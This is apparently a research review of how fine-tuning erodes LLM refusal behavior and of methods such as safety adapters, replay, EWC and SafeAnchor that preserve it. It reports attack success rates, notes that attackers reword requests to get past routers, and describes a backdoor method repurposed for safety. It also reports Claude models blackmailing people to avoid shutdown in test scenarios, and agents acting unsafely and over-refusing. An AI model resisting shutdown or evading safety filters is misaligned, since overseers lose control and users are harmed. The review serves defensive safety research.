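Gates that use only the input can therefore do almost as well as the true label, though the gap grew from 0.05 to 1.5 points with larger experts. The drop to 32.53% shows that tasks use several experts at once, so no single expert contains everything the model learned from a task.

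SETA freezes old experts but keeps their gates trainable, so later training can't change an expert but can reduce its influence on the output. This weakness matters more for safety than for these benchmarks. Both SETA and GRID also need task boundaries during training, which mark when to freeze an expert or start a new prompt. Neither paper tests safety.

### A safety adapter

A developer could apply the same idea to safety by putting refusal in its own head or adapter, freezing it, and letting customers train the other parts however they like. That training would not overwrite the refusal behavior stored in the frozen part.

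A task label is a poor way to handle safety because safety overlaps with other tasks. In Split MNIST, each image belongs to only one pair of digits, such as 0/1 or 2/3, so one label rules out the others. But a request to translate instructions for a nerve agent is also a translation task, a request for ransomware is also a coding task, and a question about untraceable poisons may look like a medical one. In a coding assistant, the label "coding" may well be known in advance, but it applies equally to harmful and harmless requests. The only label that would help is "harmful", and assigning it requires the judgment that safety training was supposed to provide.

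A developer also can't avoid the choice by leaving the frozen safety adapter on all the time. If a coding adapter is active too, the model's behavior depends on the sum of the two. In the two-weight model, the weights for task A were frozen and in use the whole time, but the answer still changed from 2 to 4 when the addition for task B was turned on.

So something has to decide from the input alone, and its errors become safety failures. Suppose 10,000 harmful requests arrive and a router sends 99% of them to a safety adapter that refuses every one. The other 100 go to a task adapter whose training did nothing to protect safety. If that adapter refuses half of them, the system gives

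$$10{,}000 \times (1 - 0.99) \times 0.5 = 50$$

harmful answers. This is an attack success rate of 0.5%, which would look excellent on a benchmark. With a router that catches 90%, there would be 500.

It is realistic to assume that the adapter is unprotected. In the experiments in *SaLoRA* (2025), LoRA fine-tuning weakened the safety of chat models even when the data contained nothing harmful. The adapter may refuse less than the assumed half of the requests the router misses, because a request disguised well enough to get past the router is more likely to get past the adapter too.

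Average accuracy also understates the risk, because attackers can reword a failed request and try again, whereas an image classifier's inputs don't change in response to its answers. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 100 rewordings would have a 39% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

Lowering the router's threshold would catch more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Suppose the 10,000 harmful requests arrive among 990,000 harmless ones, and the router wrongly flags 1% of those. The safety adapter then receives 9,900 harmless requests, as many as the harmful ones it receives. If it has learned only to refuse, it will refuse all of them.

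### How well a gated safety adapter works

A recent system shows that the idea can still work well on a fixed model. *CLEAR* (2026) freezes an aligned language model and adds a safety LoRA adapter whose strength depends on the prompt. A small network reads the model's internal activations on the prompt and produces a score $g$ between 0 and 1, and each adapted layer then computes

$$h' = (W + g\,\Delta W)\,h$$

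where $h$ is the layer's input. The gate trains on labelled harmful and harmless prompts, including jailbreaks and innocent requests that resemble them. The adapter trains only on harmful prompts paired with safe answers.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gated safety adapter reduced the attack success rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, from 32.25% to 0.50%. An ordinary safety adapter that was always on reduced it to 0.00%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.06% to 66.72%, compared with 73.46% for the gated version. Over-refusal rose from 2.8% to 4.8% with the gate and to 6.4% without it. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, over-refusal rose more with the gate, from 4.8% to 9.6%.

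A continuous gate also tolerates errors better than the all-or-nothing router in the example. On the smallest model tested, with half a billion parameters, the gate scored the harmful prompt higher only 78% of the time when given one harmful and one harmless prompt. Yet the attack success rate still fell from 22.5% to 0.25%. The adapter was probably partly active on most prompts, which protects against missed harmful prompts but makes the system more like an adapter that is always on.

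These results don't settle whether a safety adapter would keep working through continual learning. *CLEAR* keeps the underlying model frozen, and that model already refuses many harmful requests without the adapter, so it may still refuse a harmful prompt that the gate misses. If the model had since learned ten other tasks, it might be less likely to refuse. Further fine-tuning would also change the internal activations that the gate reads, which could make the gate less accurate. *CLEAR* acknowledges that harmful prompts with low scores can bypass the adapter, and it leaves robustness to changed data for future work.

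*CLEAR* computes its score once, before the answer begins, but other designs keep checking as the model generates its answer. *SafeRI* (2026), built for models that process images and text, has a detector that can switch on a safety adapter between one token and the next. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) uses a router that passes a harmful answer to a corrective adapter partway through. Checking during the answer gives the system another chance to detect harm, because a disguised request may still lead to a recognisably harmful answer. But if *SafeRI*'s detector misses a case, the model behaves exactly as it would without the adapter, so any protection has to come from the underlying weights.

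### Safety prompts

The deployer can also supply a signal that requires no decision about the input. Many chat models come with a recommended safety prompt, a few sentences placed before every conversation that tell the model to be helpful but safe. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested when to use this prompt. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on school mathematics problems with or without the safety prompt, then tested it both ways on 400 direct harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the answer the highest of five harmfulness scores.

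| Llama 2-Chat | ASR without safety prompt | ASR with safety prompt | Maths accuracy with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.75% | 0.00% | 6.52% |
| Fine-tuned without the safety prompt | 11.00% | 1.08% | 30.00% |
| Fine-tuned with the safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% | 33.51% |

The common practice of using the same format in training and deployment gave the worst result here, 18.08%. Leaving the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and restoring it afterwards cut the rate to 1.08%, but lowered maths accuracy by 3.5 points. Lyu and colleagues call this strategy "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". It also reduced the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 22.75% to 4.50%.

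A plausible explanation is that the model ties part of what it learns in fine-tuning to the format of the training examples. If every maths problem comes with the safety prompt, the model learns to comply when that prompt is present. If the prompt is left out of training, its old association with refusal survives better. Lyu and colleagues say the mechanism is not yet well understood.

The safety prompt is a task label with the same value on every input, so it makes no routing errors and applies even to a harmful request hidden inside another task. To test such requests, the researchers had GPT-4 generate 100 prompts that begin as maths problems and end by asking for a social media post encouraging dangerous behavior. Without the safety prompt, the original model complied with 4% of them. After fine-tuning without the safety prompt, the rate rose to 22%, and adding the prompt at test time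 reduced it to 5%. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the fine-tuning data was less effective, at 14% without the prompt, probably because those examples were short, direct requests, unlike the disguised ones. These figures come from a single run, and all 100 prompts end in the same kind of request.

The table also shows that, without the prompt, the fine-tuned model answered 11.00% of the harmful requests, four times as many as before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the model itself less safe, and the prompt compensates for most of that loss only while it is present. Anyone who downloads the weights can easily run the model without the prompt and lose that protection.

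The strategy also depends on keeping the safety prompt out of all later training. That is simple for one round of fine-tuning on a prepared dataset. But a developer who trains on logs of real conversations would have to strip the prompt from each of them, because it is included in every conversation with a deployed model.

*Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024) creates a similar signal deliberately. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers adds safety examples to each customer's data, with a secret prompt in front of them. The model learns to associate the secret prompt with safe answers, and the company then adds the prompt to every conversation. This method adapts the backdoor attack, in which a hidden trigger changes a model's behavior, to make the model safer. The secret prompt has to be hard to guess, since users who know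 it could try to break the association. As with an ordinary safety prompt, the protection depends on the company supplying the prompt.

### Separate classifiers

A developer can also put a separate classifier in front of the chat model, such as Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to label content as safe or unsafe. The two models share no weights, so fine-tuning the chat model can't erode the classifier, though it can still erode the chat model's own refusals.

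Such classifiers also have to be built for the kind of prompt they are used to detect. *CLEAR* compared its gate with PromptGuard, a smaller classifier that detects jailbreaks and instructions hidden in a prompt. PromptGuard flagged nearly everything in a test set of harmful requests and harmless ones that resembled them, because it was designed for a different purpose.

Harmful requests that a classifier misses reach the chat model, just as those the router missed reached the task adapter in the earlier example. That adapter refused half of the 100 missed requests and gave 50 harmful answers. A chat model that still refused 98% of them would give 2.

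## Does safety behavior have a task boundary?

The claim that safety has no task boundary can mean that safety training never ends at a definite point, which is mostly false. It can also mean that no input is labeled as a safety input, which is true. Finally, it can mean that safety has to cover tasks the model hasn't learned yet, which creates the most problems for methods built around boundaries.

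### Where safety training ends

The two-task setup that Alssum and colleagues study has a clear boundary. A company first trains the model for safety on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests and half harmless requests that resemble them. It then runs the customer's fine-tuning itself, so it knows exactly when to save whatever a boundary-based method needs. People who download a finished chat model have a similar boundary because they can use the downloaded weights as the anchor, but they usually don't have the developer's safety examples.

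Developers may also train safety in several rounds. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment as a sequence of tasks, each with its own pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers. Its example is an assistant that first learns to be helpful and harmless in general, then adapts to fields such as medicine, law or customer service. Each round ends at a task boundary, where the method adds a 20% sample of the task's data to a replay buffer. It also filters the weight update before merging it into the model, and scales down the part that overlaps with earlier updates.

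Protecting what a model learned in earlier rounds of training works best when each new round adds behavior rather than correcting it. If the first round teaches a model to refuse every question about drug doses, and the second teaches it to answer the ordinary ones, a method that protects the first round will make the correction harder to learn. Task boundaries mark when each round ended, but someone still has to decide which earlier behavior to keep.

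A single round of training can also combine safety with other skills. Anthropic trains its Claude models for safety with documents about the model's intended character, example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards good behavior in simulated situations (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). Only some of the reinforcement-learning environments target harmlessness. If a developer mixes those with the rest, the model learns safety and other skills at the same time, with no boundary between them. There is still a boundary between the finished model and any later training.

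### Inputs that carry no safety label

As with the safety adapter, something has to judge each request, because requests aren't labelled as harmful. Agents are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file system or a web browser, and even a perfect detector of harmful requests would miss some of the harm they can do.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives examples of legitimate requests that an agent can carry out dangerously. One user asks for a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin for a patient but doesn't give the amount. Another asks the agent to free as much disk space as possible. A third asks it to send firefighters to a burning building, and refusing that request could be one of the least safe responses.

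In one simulated run, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model tried to change the patient's prescription before reading any records, then guessed a new dose of 1,500 mg twice a day. After safety training, the same model asked the user for the dose. The request was the same both times, so a label on it could not have distinguished the two responses. The danger depended on what the agent did and what it checked first.

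### Tasks the model learns later

Safety training includes examples of only the harms that someone anticipated. A skill the model learns later can create new ways to cause harm that those examples don't cover.

In the two-weight model, let task A stand for safety training and task B for a new skill. With the boundary in the right place, EWC moves the weights from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 2.5)$. The answer on task A stays at 2 and the penalty is zero, so EWC has succeeded by every measure of forgetting. Now let the input $(0, 2)$ stand for a harmful use of the new skill, with a safe answer of 0. Before task B, the model answered 0 only because its second weight was 0, which meant it couldn't use the second number. After task B, it answers 5. No pair of weights gives the right answers for task A, task B and the harmful input. A larger network could give all three, but nothing in its training so far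 would push it to.

Something similar happens in real agents. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmless demonstrations of web navigation. They then gave the models harmful web tasks and recorded how many each one refused and how many it completed. The two rates are related by

$$\text{ASR} = (1 - r)\,c$$

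where $r$ is the share of harmful tasks the model refuses and $c$ is the share of the remaining tasks it completes. Fine-tuning can raise the attack success rate by lowering $r$, which is safety erosion, or by raising $c$, which is skill. The last column of the table combines each model's old $r$ with its new $c$, to estimate the result if fine-tuning had left the refusal rate alone.

| Model | Refusal rate, before → after | ASR, before → after | Estimated ASR with the old refusal rate |
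|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.75% → 7.94% | 23.81% → 61.90% | 45.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 3.17% → 4.76% | 26.98% → 53.97% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.17% → 12.70% | 14.29% → 57.14% | 63.4% |

After fine-tuning, Qwen refused more harmful tasks than before but also completed four times as many. Before fine-tuning, it neither refused nor completed 83% of them, and it completed only 3% of harmless web tasks, so its low attack success rate was probably due mostly to a lack of skill. Llama refused fewer harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but this explains less than half of the increase in the harmful tasks it completed.

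The estimate assumes that the model would complete the tasks it refuses as often as it completes the others. The test also seems to have used only 63 harmful tasks, since the percentages are all multiples of 1/63. If so, Qwen's refusals rose from two to eight.

Refusals did fall on the coding tasks in the same study, in all five models tested. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate on harmful tasks fell from 19.86% to 3.15%, while its attack success rate rose from 50.23% to 77.82%. By the same calculation, keeping its old refusal rate would have prevented only about half of that increase.

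An agent can also gain skill from instructions. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents harmless "skills", which are reusable procedures curated by experts or distilled by researchers from records of agents at work. The skills improved performance on harmless tasks, but they also led agents to take more unsafe actions on harmful requests, in all five models and on all three benchmarks. If a skill only provides guidance and the weights stay fixed, the model hasn't forgotten anything, so a method that protects weights has no change to prevent.

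### Missing coverage or lost behavior?

The agents in Plaut's study also scored poorly on safety before he fine-tuned them, so the low scores can't reflect safe behavior lost during his fine-tuning. He ran 19 open-weight models on 144 simulated tasks, most of them legitimate requests with hidden risks, and had other models score the results for safety from 0 to 3. One of the two scoring models gave all 19 averages between 1.23 and 1.80, and gave the proprietary GPT-5 an average of 2.62. The open models typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information.

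Plaut then trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of better and worse responses to half the tasks, and tested them on the other half. Some models trained for safety first and helpfulness second. He measured how much of the safety gain survived:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

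Here $S$ is the average safety score. The fraction of the safety gain retained is 0 if helpfulness training reversed the whole gain and 1 if it reversed none. Individual results ranged from 0.64 to 1.05 and averaged 0.84. When safety training came second, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived.

After training on safety examples from tool use, the models retained most of what they learned. This suggests that they needed such examples more than they needed protection against forgetting. However, the helpfulness training used the same kind of tasks, so it didn't test whether safety behavior lasts when models learn a new skill. Plaut used one benchmark and one training method, and hasn't ruled out that his helpfulness training was ineffective.

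Anthropic reached a similar diagnosis for much larger models. In fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether other training had encouraged this behavior, but concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had used ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough for models used mostly for chat but not for agents.

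Their attempts to close the gap also show that safety training can improve behavior in situations it contains no examples of. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of good behavior in similar scenarios reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for acting well, the rate fell to 3%, and to about 1% with a larger dataset of 85 million tokens. A dataset of only 3 million tokens worked equally well. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model used no tools in these conversations, but training on them improved its behavior when it had tools.

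So a behavior learned before the boundary can extend to a skill learned after it, but it is much harder to know how far. The researchers already had scenarios to test for blackmail, whereas nobody can test a model on a skill it doesn't have yet. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, warns against assuming that standard safety data will keep generalizing as well as it used to while training environments change and multiply.

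### Three definitions of preserved safety

Researchers have turned "keep the model safe" into a formal goal in different ways. Alssum and colleagues make safety the first of two tasks. If $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the weights after safety training and $\theta^*$ the weights after the customer's fine-tuning, they want

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

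where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on the original safety data.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, adapt a safe model $\theta_0$ to several domains in turn, such as medicine, law and code. They require the safety score $S$ to stay close to its starting value after every domain $t$:

$$S(\theta_t) \ge (1 - \epsilon)\,S(\theta_0) \quad \text{for all } t$$

Because the bound is always relative to the original model's score, small losses can't add up unnoticed. With a starting score of 90% and a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 5%, the score must never fall below 85.5%. If each model only had to retain 95% of its predecessor's score, the score could fall to 54% after ten domains.

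*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* defines safety as a region of weight space, called a safety basin, within which the attack success rate stays below a threshold. At the edge of the basin, safety collapses abruptly. To estimate how much room a model has, the method shifts its weights in random directions and averages how far the attack success rate stays below 100%. Call this average $V$. The goal is then

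$$V(\theta_0) - V(\theta_t) \le \delta \quad \text{for all } t$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated loss. Two models with the same attack success rate can have different values of $V$, since one may be closer to the edge.

| | What must hold | Boundaries assumed | Inputs used to judge safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | The loss on the safety data stays about the same | One, between safety training and fine-tuning | The original safety dataset |
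| Guo and colleagues | The safety score stays within a fraction of its original value | One after safety training and one after each domain | Fixed safety test sets |
| *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* | The weights stay within the basin, up to a tolerance | A safe starting point, with tasks that arrive in sequence | A fixed set of harmful requests |

In *SafeAnchor*, the $t$ in "for all $t$" counts domains, not training steps. At the end of each domain, the system measures the refusal rate on 200 harmful requests and runs corrective training if it has fallen too far. This check could miss a drop in safety that recovers before the domain ends.

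The basin definition depends least on task boundaries, because a set of weights is either inside the region or outside it, whatever task the model is learning. In the accompanying text, the model must stay inside the region throughout training, although the formula has only one value of $t$ per task. Measuring $V$ at every step would take a lot of computation, so the method filters the training examples instead of enforcing the constraint directly.

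All three definitions judge safety on inputs chosen without regard to what the model will learn next. An agent could learn to manage databases, delete one by mistake and still satisfy any of them. To cover such cases, a developer could add a requirement for each new domain:

$$S_j(\theta_t) \ge s_{\min} \quad \text{for every domain } j \le t$$

where $S_j$ measures safety on the risks that domain $j$ introduces. The minimum $s_{\min}$ has to be an absolute number, because a model without the skill provides no meaningful earlier score to compare with. Someone also has to notice that a new domain has begun and write a test for it, which makes the requirement depend on boundaries again.

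### The closest standard scenario

Of the three scenarios that van de Ven and colleagues describe, domain-incremental learning fits safety best. The model must decide whether and how to help safely in every domain, and it receives no task identity at test time. Task-incremental learning would require a task label, which doesn't exist here. Class-incremental learning would require the model to infer which task an input belongs to, but responding safely doesn't depend on identifying which stage of training a request resembles.

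Safety behavior fits the domain-incremental setting imperfectly, mainly because of the training data. In the domain-incremental version of Split MNIST, every pair of digits comes with labels for the question the network must answer, such as whether a digit is even or odd. A customer's mathematics dataset, however, contains no harmful requests and no refusals. The equivalent in Split MNIST would be a network that learned to tell even from odd on zeros and ones, then received the other four pairs with labels only for stroke thickness. A method that prevented all forgetting would preserve the network's accuracy on zeros and ones, but nothing would guarantee that it could tell even from odd better than chance on the other eight digits.

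The set of right answers also changes for safety behavior. In the digit task, the model chooses between even and odd for every pair of digits. An agent with access to medical records has to learn to check a dose, and examples of refusal don't show it how. The standard tests also cover only domains the model has trained on, while users can ask a deployed model for anything.

### Is safety just another learned behavior?

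Alssum and colleagues attribute the loss of safety during fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting. On this view, new training overwrites refusal just as it overwrites anything else the model has learned, because they all depend on the same weights. If so, methods that protect ordinary tasks should also protect safety.

The mathematics of the methods supports this view. *SafeAnchor* finds the directions in weight space that matter most to safety, stores them as the columns of a matrix $V_{\text{safe}}$, and removes them from each training gradient $g$:

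$$\tilde g = g - V_{\text{safe}}V_{\text{safe}}^\top g$$

If $V_{\text{safe}}$ has a single column, $g_{\text{ref}}$ scaled to length 1, this is the projection in A-GEM. The remaining differences are that A-GEM applies the projection only when the gradients conflict, and that *SafeAnchor* gets its directions from the Fisher information and relaxes the projection in layers that matter less to safety.

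Safety behavior also seems to erode for mundane reasons. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* reports experiments on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters in which the training examples with the largest gradients damaged safety the most. Many of these examples came from short-answer tasks, where the aligned model would have given a longer answer than the one in the training data. Training the model to correct this mismatch changes its weights, even though answer length has nothing to do with harm. In Plaut's experiments, safety outlasted helpfulness, so it isn't always the more fragile behavior.

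This is good evidence that ordinary forgetting explains much of the loss when a model stops refusing requests it used to refuse. Harmful training data is a partial exception because, as Alssum and colleagues point out, it also contradicts what the model learned earlier. A method therefore has to keep the model from learning part of the new task as well as from forgetting the old one.

But forgetting concerns responses that a model once had. Whether a model will use a new skill safely also depends on how far its earlier training generalizes. Safety training has the same kind of limits here as any other training, and nobody expects a network trained only on zeros and ones to recognize a seven. However, people apply a stricter standard to safety. They can wait for a translation model to be trained on Finnish, but they need a model that learns to operate a bank account to do so safely from the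 first day.

A method can therefore prevent forgetting completely and still not meet that standard. According to the estimates above, two of the three models in the web tests by Hahm and colleagues would have completed more than half of the harmful tasks even if such a method had kept refusals at their earlier level.

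## How much safety survives when the boundaries are known?

The fairest test of a boundary-based method provides the exact points at which safety training ended and each later task began. In such tests, these methods have preserved anywhere from very little to nearly all of a model's safety behavior. The difference comes mostly from what a method saves at the end of safety training, and a few hundred examples of safe behavior seem to be the most useful thing to save.

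### One boundary

Alssum and colleagues tested the simplest case, with one boundary between safety training and a customer's fine-tuning. They started from the plain pre-trained Llama-2-7B instead of the chat version, so they controlled both stages. After safety training, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 5,000 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative (SST2), or 10,000 Python examples. Some methods also used a buffer of safety examples equal to 5% of the customer's data (250 or 500 examples). They then used Llama Guard 3 to judge the model's answers to three collections of harmful requests.

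| Method | Safety examples during fine-tuning | ASR after maths | ASR after sentiment | ASR after code | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | None | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| EWC | None | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| MagMax | None | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8% |
| Learning without Forgetting | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| A-GEM | 5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% |
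| Dark Experience Replay | 5% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| Refresh Learning | 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

MagMax merges the models from the two stages after training, keeping the larger of the two changes to each weight. Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores each safety example with the safety-trained model's logits (the raw scores behind its output probabilities) and trains the model to keep reproducing those logits. Refresh Learning also replays the examples but adds a small "unlearning" step before each update.

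Every method reduced the ASR, but only the three that store safety examples kept it below 2% on all three tasks. These three lost two or three points of maths accuracy, and Refresh Learning also lost eight points on sentiment. The buffer of safety examples can be very small. In runs where a tenth of the customer's maths data was harmful, DER's ASR was 2.3% with 250 examples and 3.5% with 50.

EWC protected too little on maths and too much on code, where its pass rate fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. Its penalty strength may have been wrong for both tasks, which is an easy mistake to make given van de Ven's results on Fisher computations. The 44.8% may therefore reflect tuning as much as EWC itself.

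The differences between methods grew when the training data included harmful examples. When a fifth of the maths data was harmful, Learning without Forgetting's ASR rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER and 83.3% for plain fine-tuning. This version of Learning without Forgetting keeps the model's final internal activations close to those of the safety-trained model, but only on the customer's own data. If that data contains harmful requests with harmful answers, one part of the loss rewards the answer while the other keeps the model near the activations that led to a refusal. DER doesn't depend on the customer's data for its safety signal. A-GEM also has safety examples, but its ASR rose to 16.6% when just a tenth of the maths data was harmful.

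The low attack success rates for Learning without Forgetting may be unreliable. Alssum and colleagues report the same three rates for clean data and for data that is 10% harmful, which would be very unlikely for separate training runs, so one set may be a copying error. The tables also give only one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs, so the small differences among the best methods mean little.

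Models trained with the safest methods also refused more harmless requests. After fine-tuning on maths data that was 10% harmful, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 3.0% for Learning without Forgetting and 1.3% for plain fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal only in runs with harmful data, so the rate after fine-tuning on clean data is unknown.

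DER also reduced ASR in other models on the maths task, from 83.7% with plain fine-tuning to 7.1% on Mistral-7B, and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma-2B.

### Does it matter which stage comes first?

In an earlier study, *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the base Llama-2-7B on one safety task and one capability task, in both orders. They tested all nine pairings of three safety tasks with three capability tasks. In every pair, the model forgot more of the first task when it was the safety task than when it was the capability task. The average losses were about 18 points for safety and 4 for capability, the reverse of the pattern in Plaut's agents.

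This study measured safety differently, using three tasks that did not test refusal: recognising toxic statements, answering questions about social groups without bias, and responding well when a user objects to an offensive remark. The losses ranged from less than 1 point to 47, and the researchers suspect that similar answer formats explain some of the variation.

They also looked for a reason in the shape of the loss. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the change in the weights during the second stage and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the first task's loss. Near a minimum,

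$$\text{increase in first-task loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(H)\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\rho(H)$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. This is the same quadratic approximation that EWC uses. The same amount of later training can therefore do more damage if the first task ended in a sharp minimum. Two of the three safety tasks ended in much sharper minima than the capability tasks did, and those two also suffered the largest losses. With only six tasks, this is suggestive at best.

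When Ung and colleagues added a third stage with a random 5% of the original safety data, about 113 examples, the model's performance nearly returned to its earlier level. Small buffers also worked in the later experiments.

### What SafeAnchor does at each switch

When a model is trained on several tasks in a row, a method must either refresh what it saved or keep it unchanged. Guo and colleagues adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct to medicine, then law, then code, with 5,000 examples per domain. The experimenter tells their method, SafeAnchor, when each switch occurs.

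Before the first domain, it uses 500 safety examples to choose the directions in weight space it will protect, about eight per layer. It also records how often the original model refuses 200 harmful requests. For each domain, it then takes the following steps:

1. It starts a new LoRA adapter and uses the model from the end of the previous domain as the reference model.
2. During training, it removes most of each update's component along the protected directions. A separate penalty keeps the model's outputs on the safety examples close to those of the reference model.
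3. When the domain ends, it measures the refusal rate on the 200 requests. If this has fallen below 95% of the original rate, it trains for 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and domain data, then checks again. It can repeat this once.
4. It recomputes the protected directions on the adapted model and merges them with the old ones.

The output penalty compares the current model with the previous one, while the alarm in step 3 compares it with the first. With the penalty alone, the damage from each domain would become part of the reference for the next, much as it does when online EWC moves its anchor. The alarm can detect losses that build up this way because its threshold stays fixed.

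Guo and colleagues report a safety score instead of an attack success rate (ASR). The score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests, truthfulness on a test of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and lack of bias on questions about social groups (BBQ), so a higher score means a safer model. The results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Safety score, Llama | Safety score, Mistral | Domain performance, Llama |
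|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 88.7 | 38.2 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 39.2 | 62.7 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 48.8 | 59.4 |
| 10% safety data mixed into each domain | 64.8 | 61.2 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad, which removes conflicting gradients | 67.4 | 63.8 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 82.6 | 61.4 |

EWC recovered less than a fifth of the score that plain LoRA lost. One possible reason is that Guo and colleagues recompute its Fisher information for each domain. If they use the domain's own data, as standard EWC does, the penalty increasingly protects medical and legal skills, and protects safety only incidentally, if at all.

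SafeAnchor did much better, and most of its protection seems to come from the first boundary. When the researchers kept the protected directions fixed from the original model, it scored 80.1, which closed 36.5 points of the 41.6-point gap between plain LoRA and the full method. Recomputing the directions after each domain added the other 5.1. The version with fixed directions still used later boundaries, because it moved its reference model and ran its alarm at every switch, but those parts contributed only 1.3 and 1.5 points when the researchers added them one at a time.

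Some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. It sets the alarm's threshold at 86.83, which is 95% of the starting combined safety score of 91.4, but the alarm measures only refusals. Every run supposedly ended above that threshold, with repairs in three of 15 checks, yet the average final score is 85.2. The combined score may have fallen while refusals stayed high. The starting score is hard to explain too, because an average of 91.4 requires at least 74% on TruthfulQA. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* reports about 38% to 43% for newer models, though it may score the test differently. The ranking of the methods could still be right, but the exact scores deserve less trust than their small error bars suggest.

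### Teaching refusals or preserving them

Replay can protect safety in two ways. A developer can train the model on written safe answers, which teaches it to give those answers regardless of how it responded before. Or the developer can train the model to match its original logits, which teaches it to keep responding as it did. Most earlier experiments tested only one of these methods or combined it with something else. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) tested each alone, both together, and neither.

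They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Python code, summaries of German news articles, and science questions, with 5,000 examples per task. The replay buffer held 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers. They filled it before the first task and mixed all of it into every task. The logits always came from the original model. Unlike SafeAnchor, these methods therefore store nothing at later task switches.

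Without replay, the ASR rose in all six possible orders of the three tasks, on both models.

| Task order | Mistral, no replay | Mistral, both kinds of replay | Llama, no replay | Llama, both kinds of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 52.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 6.2% | 43.3% | 0.8% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 8.3% | 19.6% | 2.1% |
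| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 6.7% | 52.1% | 1.2% |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 6.2% | 33.8% | 0.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 8.3% | 24.6% | 0.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 8.8% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Average after fine-tuning | 68.7% | 7.4% | 33.5% | 1.1% |

Without replay, task order mattered a lot. Training on code raised Llama's ASR by about 25 points when it came first, but lowered ASR on both models by 2.5 to 15 points in both orders where it came last. A task's effect on safety therefore isn't fixed, so a developer can't measure each task once and add up the results for a sequence. Guo and colleagues found much less variation for plain LoRA, with final scores between 40.5 and 44.9 across all six orders, but they used different tasks and a combined score.

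Ordinary measures of forgetting on coding, summaries and science questions would have missed most of this. Without replay, the models lost at most 2.3 points on average from their best scores on the earlier tasks.

The two kinds of replay had very different effects. The next table shows over-refusal for the three orders in which the researchers ran every combination. They measured it on OR-Bench-hard, a set of difficult harmless prompts, and for Llama also on XSTest, an easier set.

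| Training | Mistral ASR | Mistral over-refusal | Llama ASR | Llama over-refusal, hard set | Llama over-refusal, easier set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Matching logits | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Training on safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
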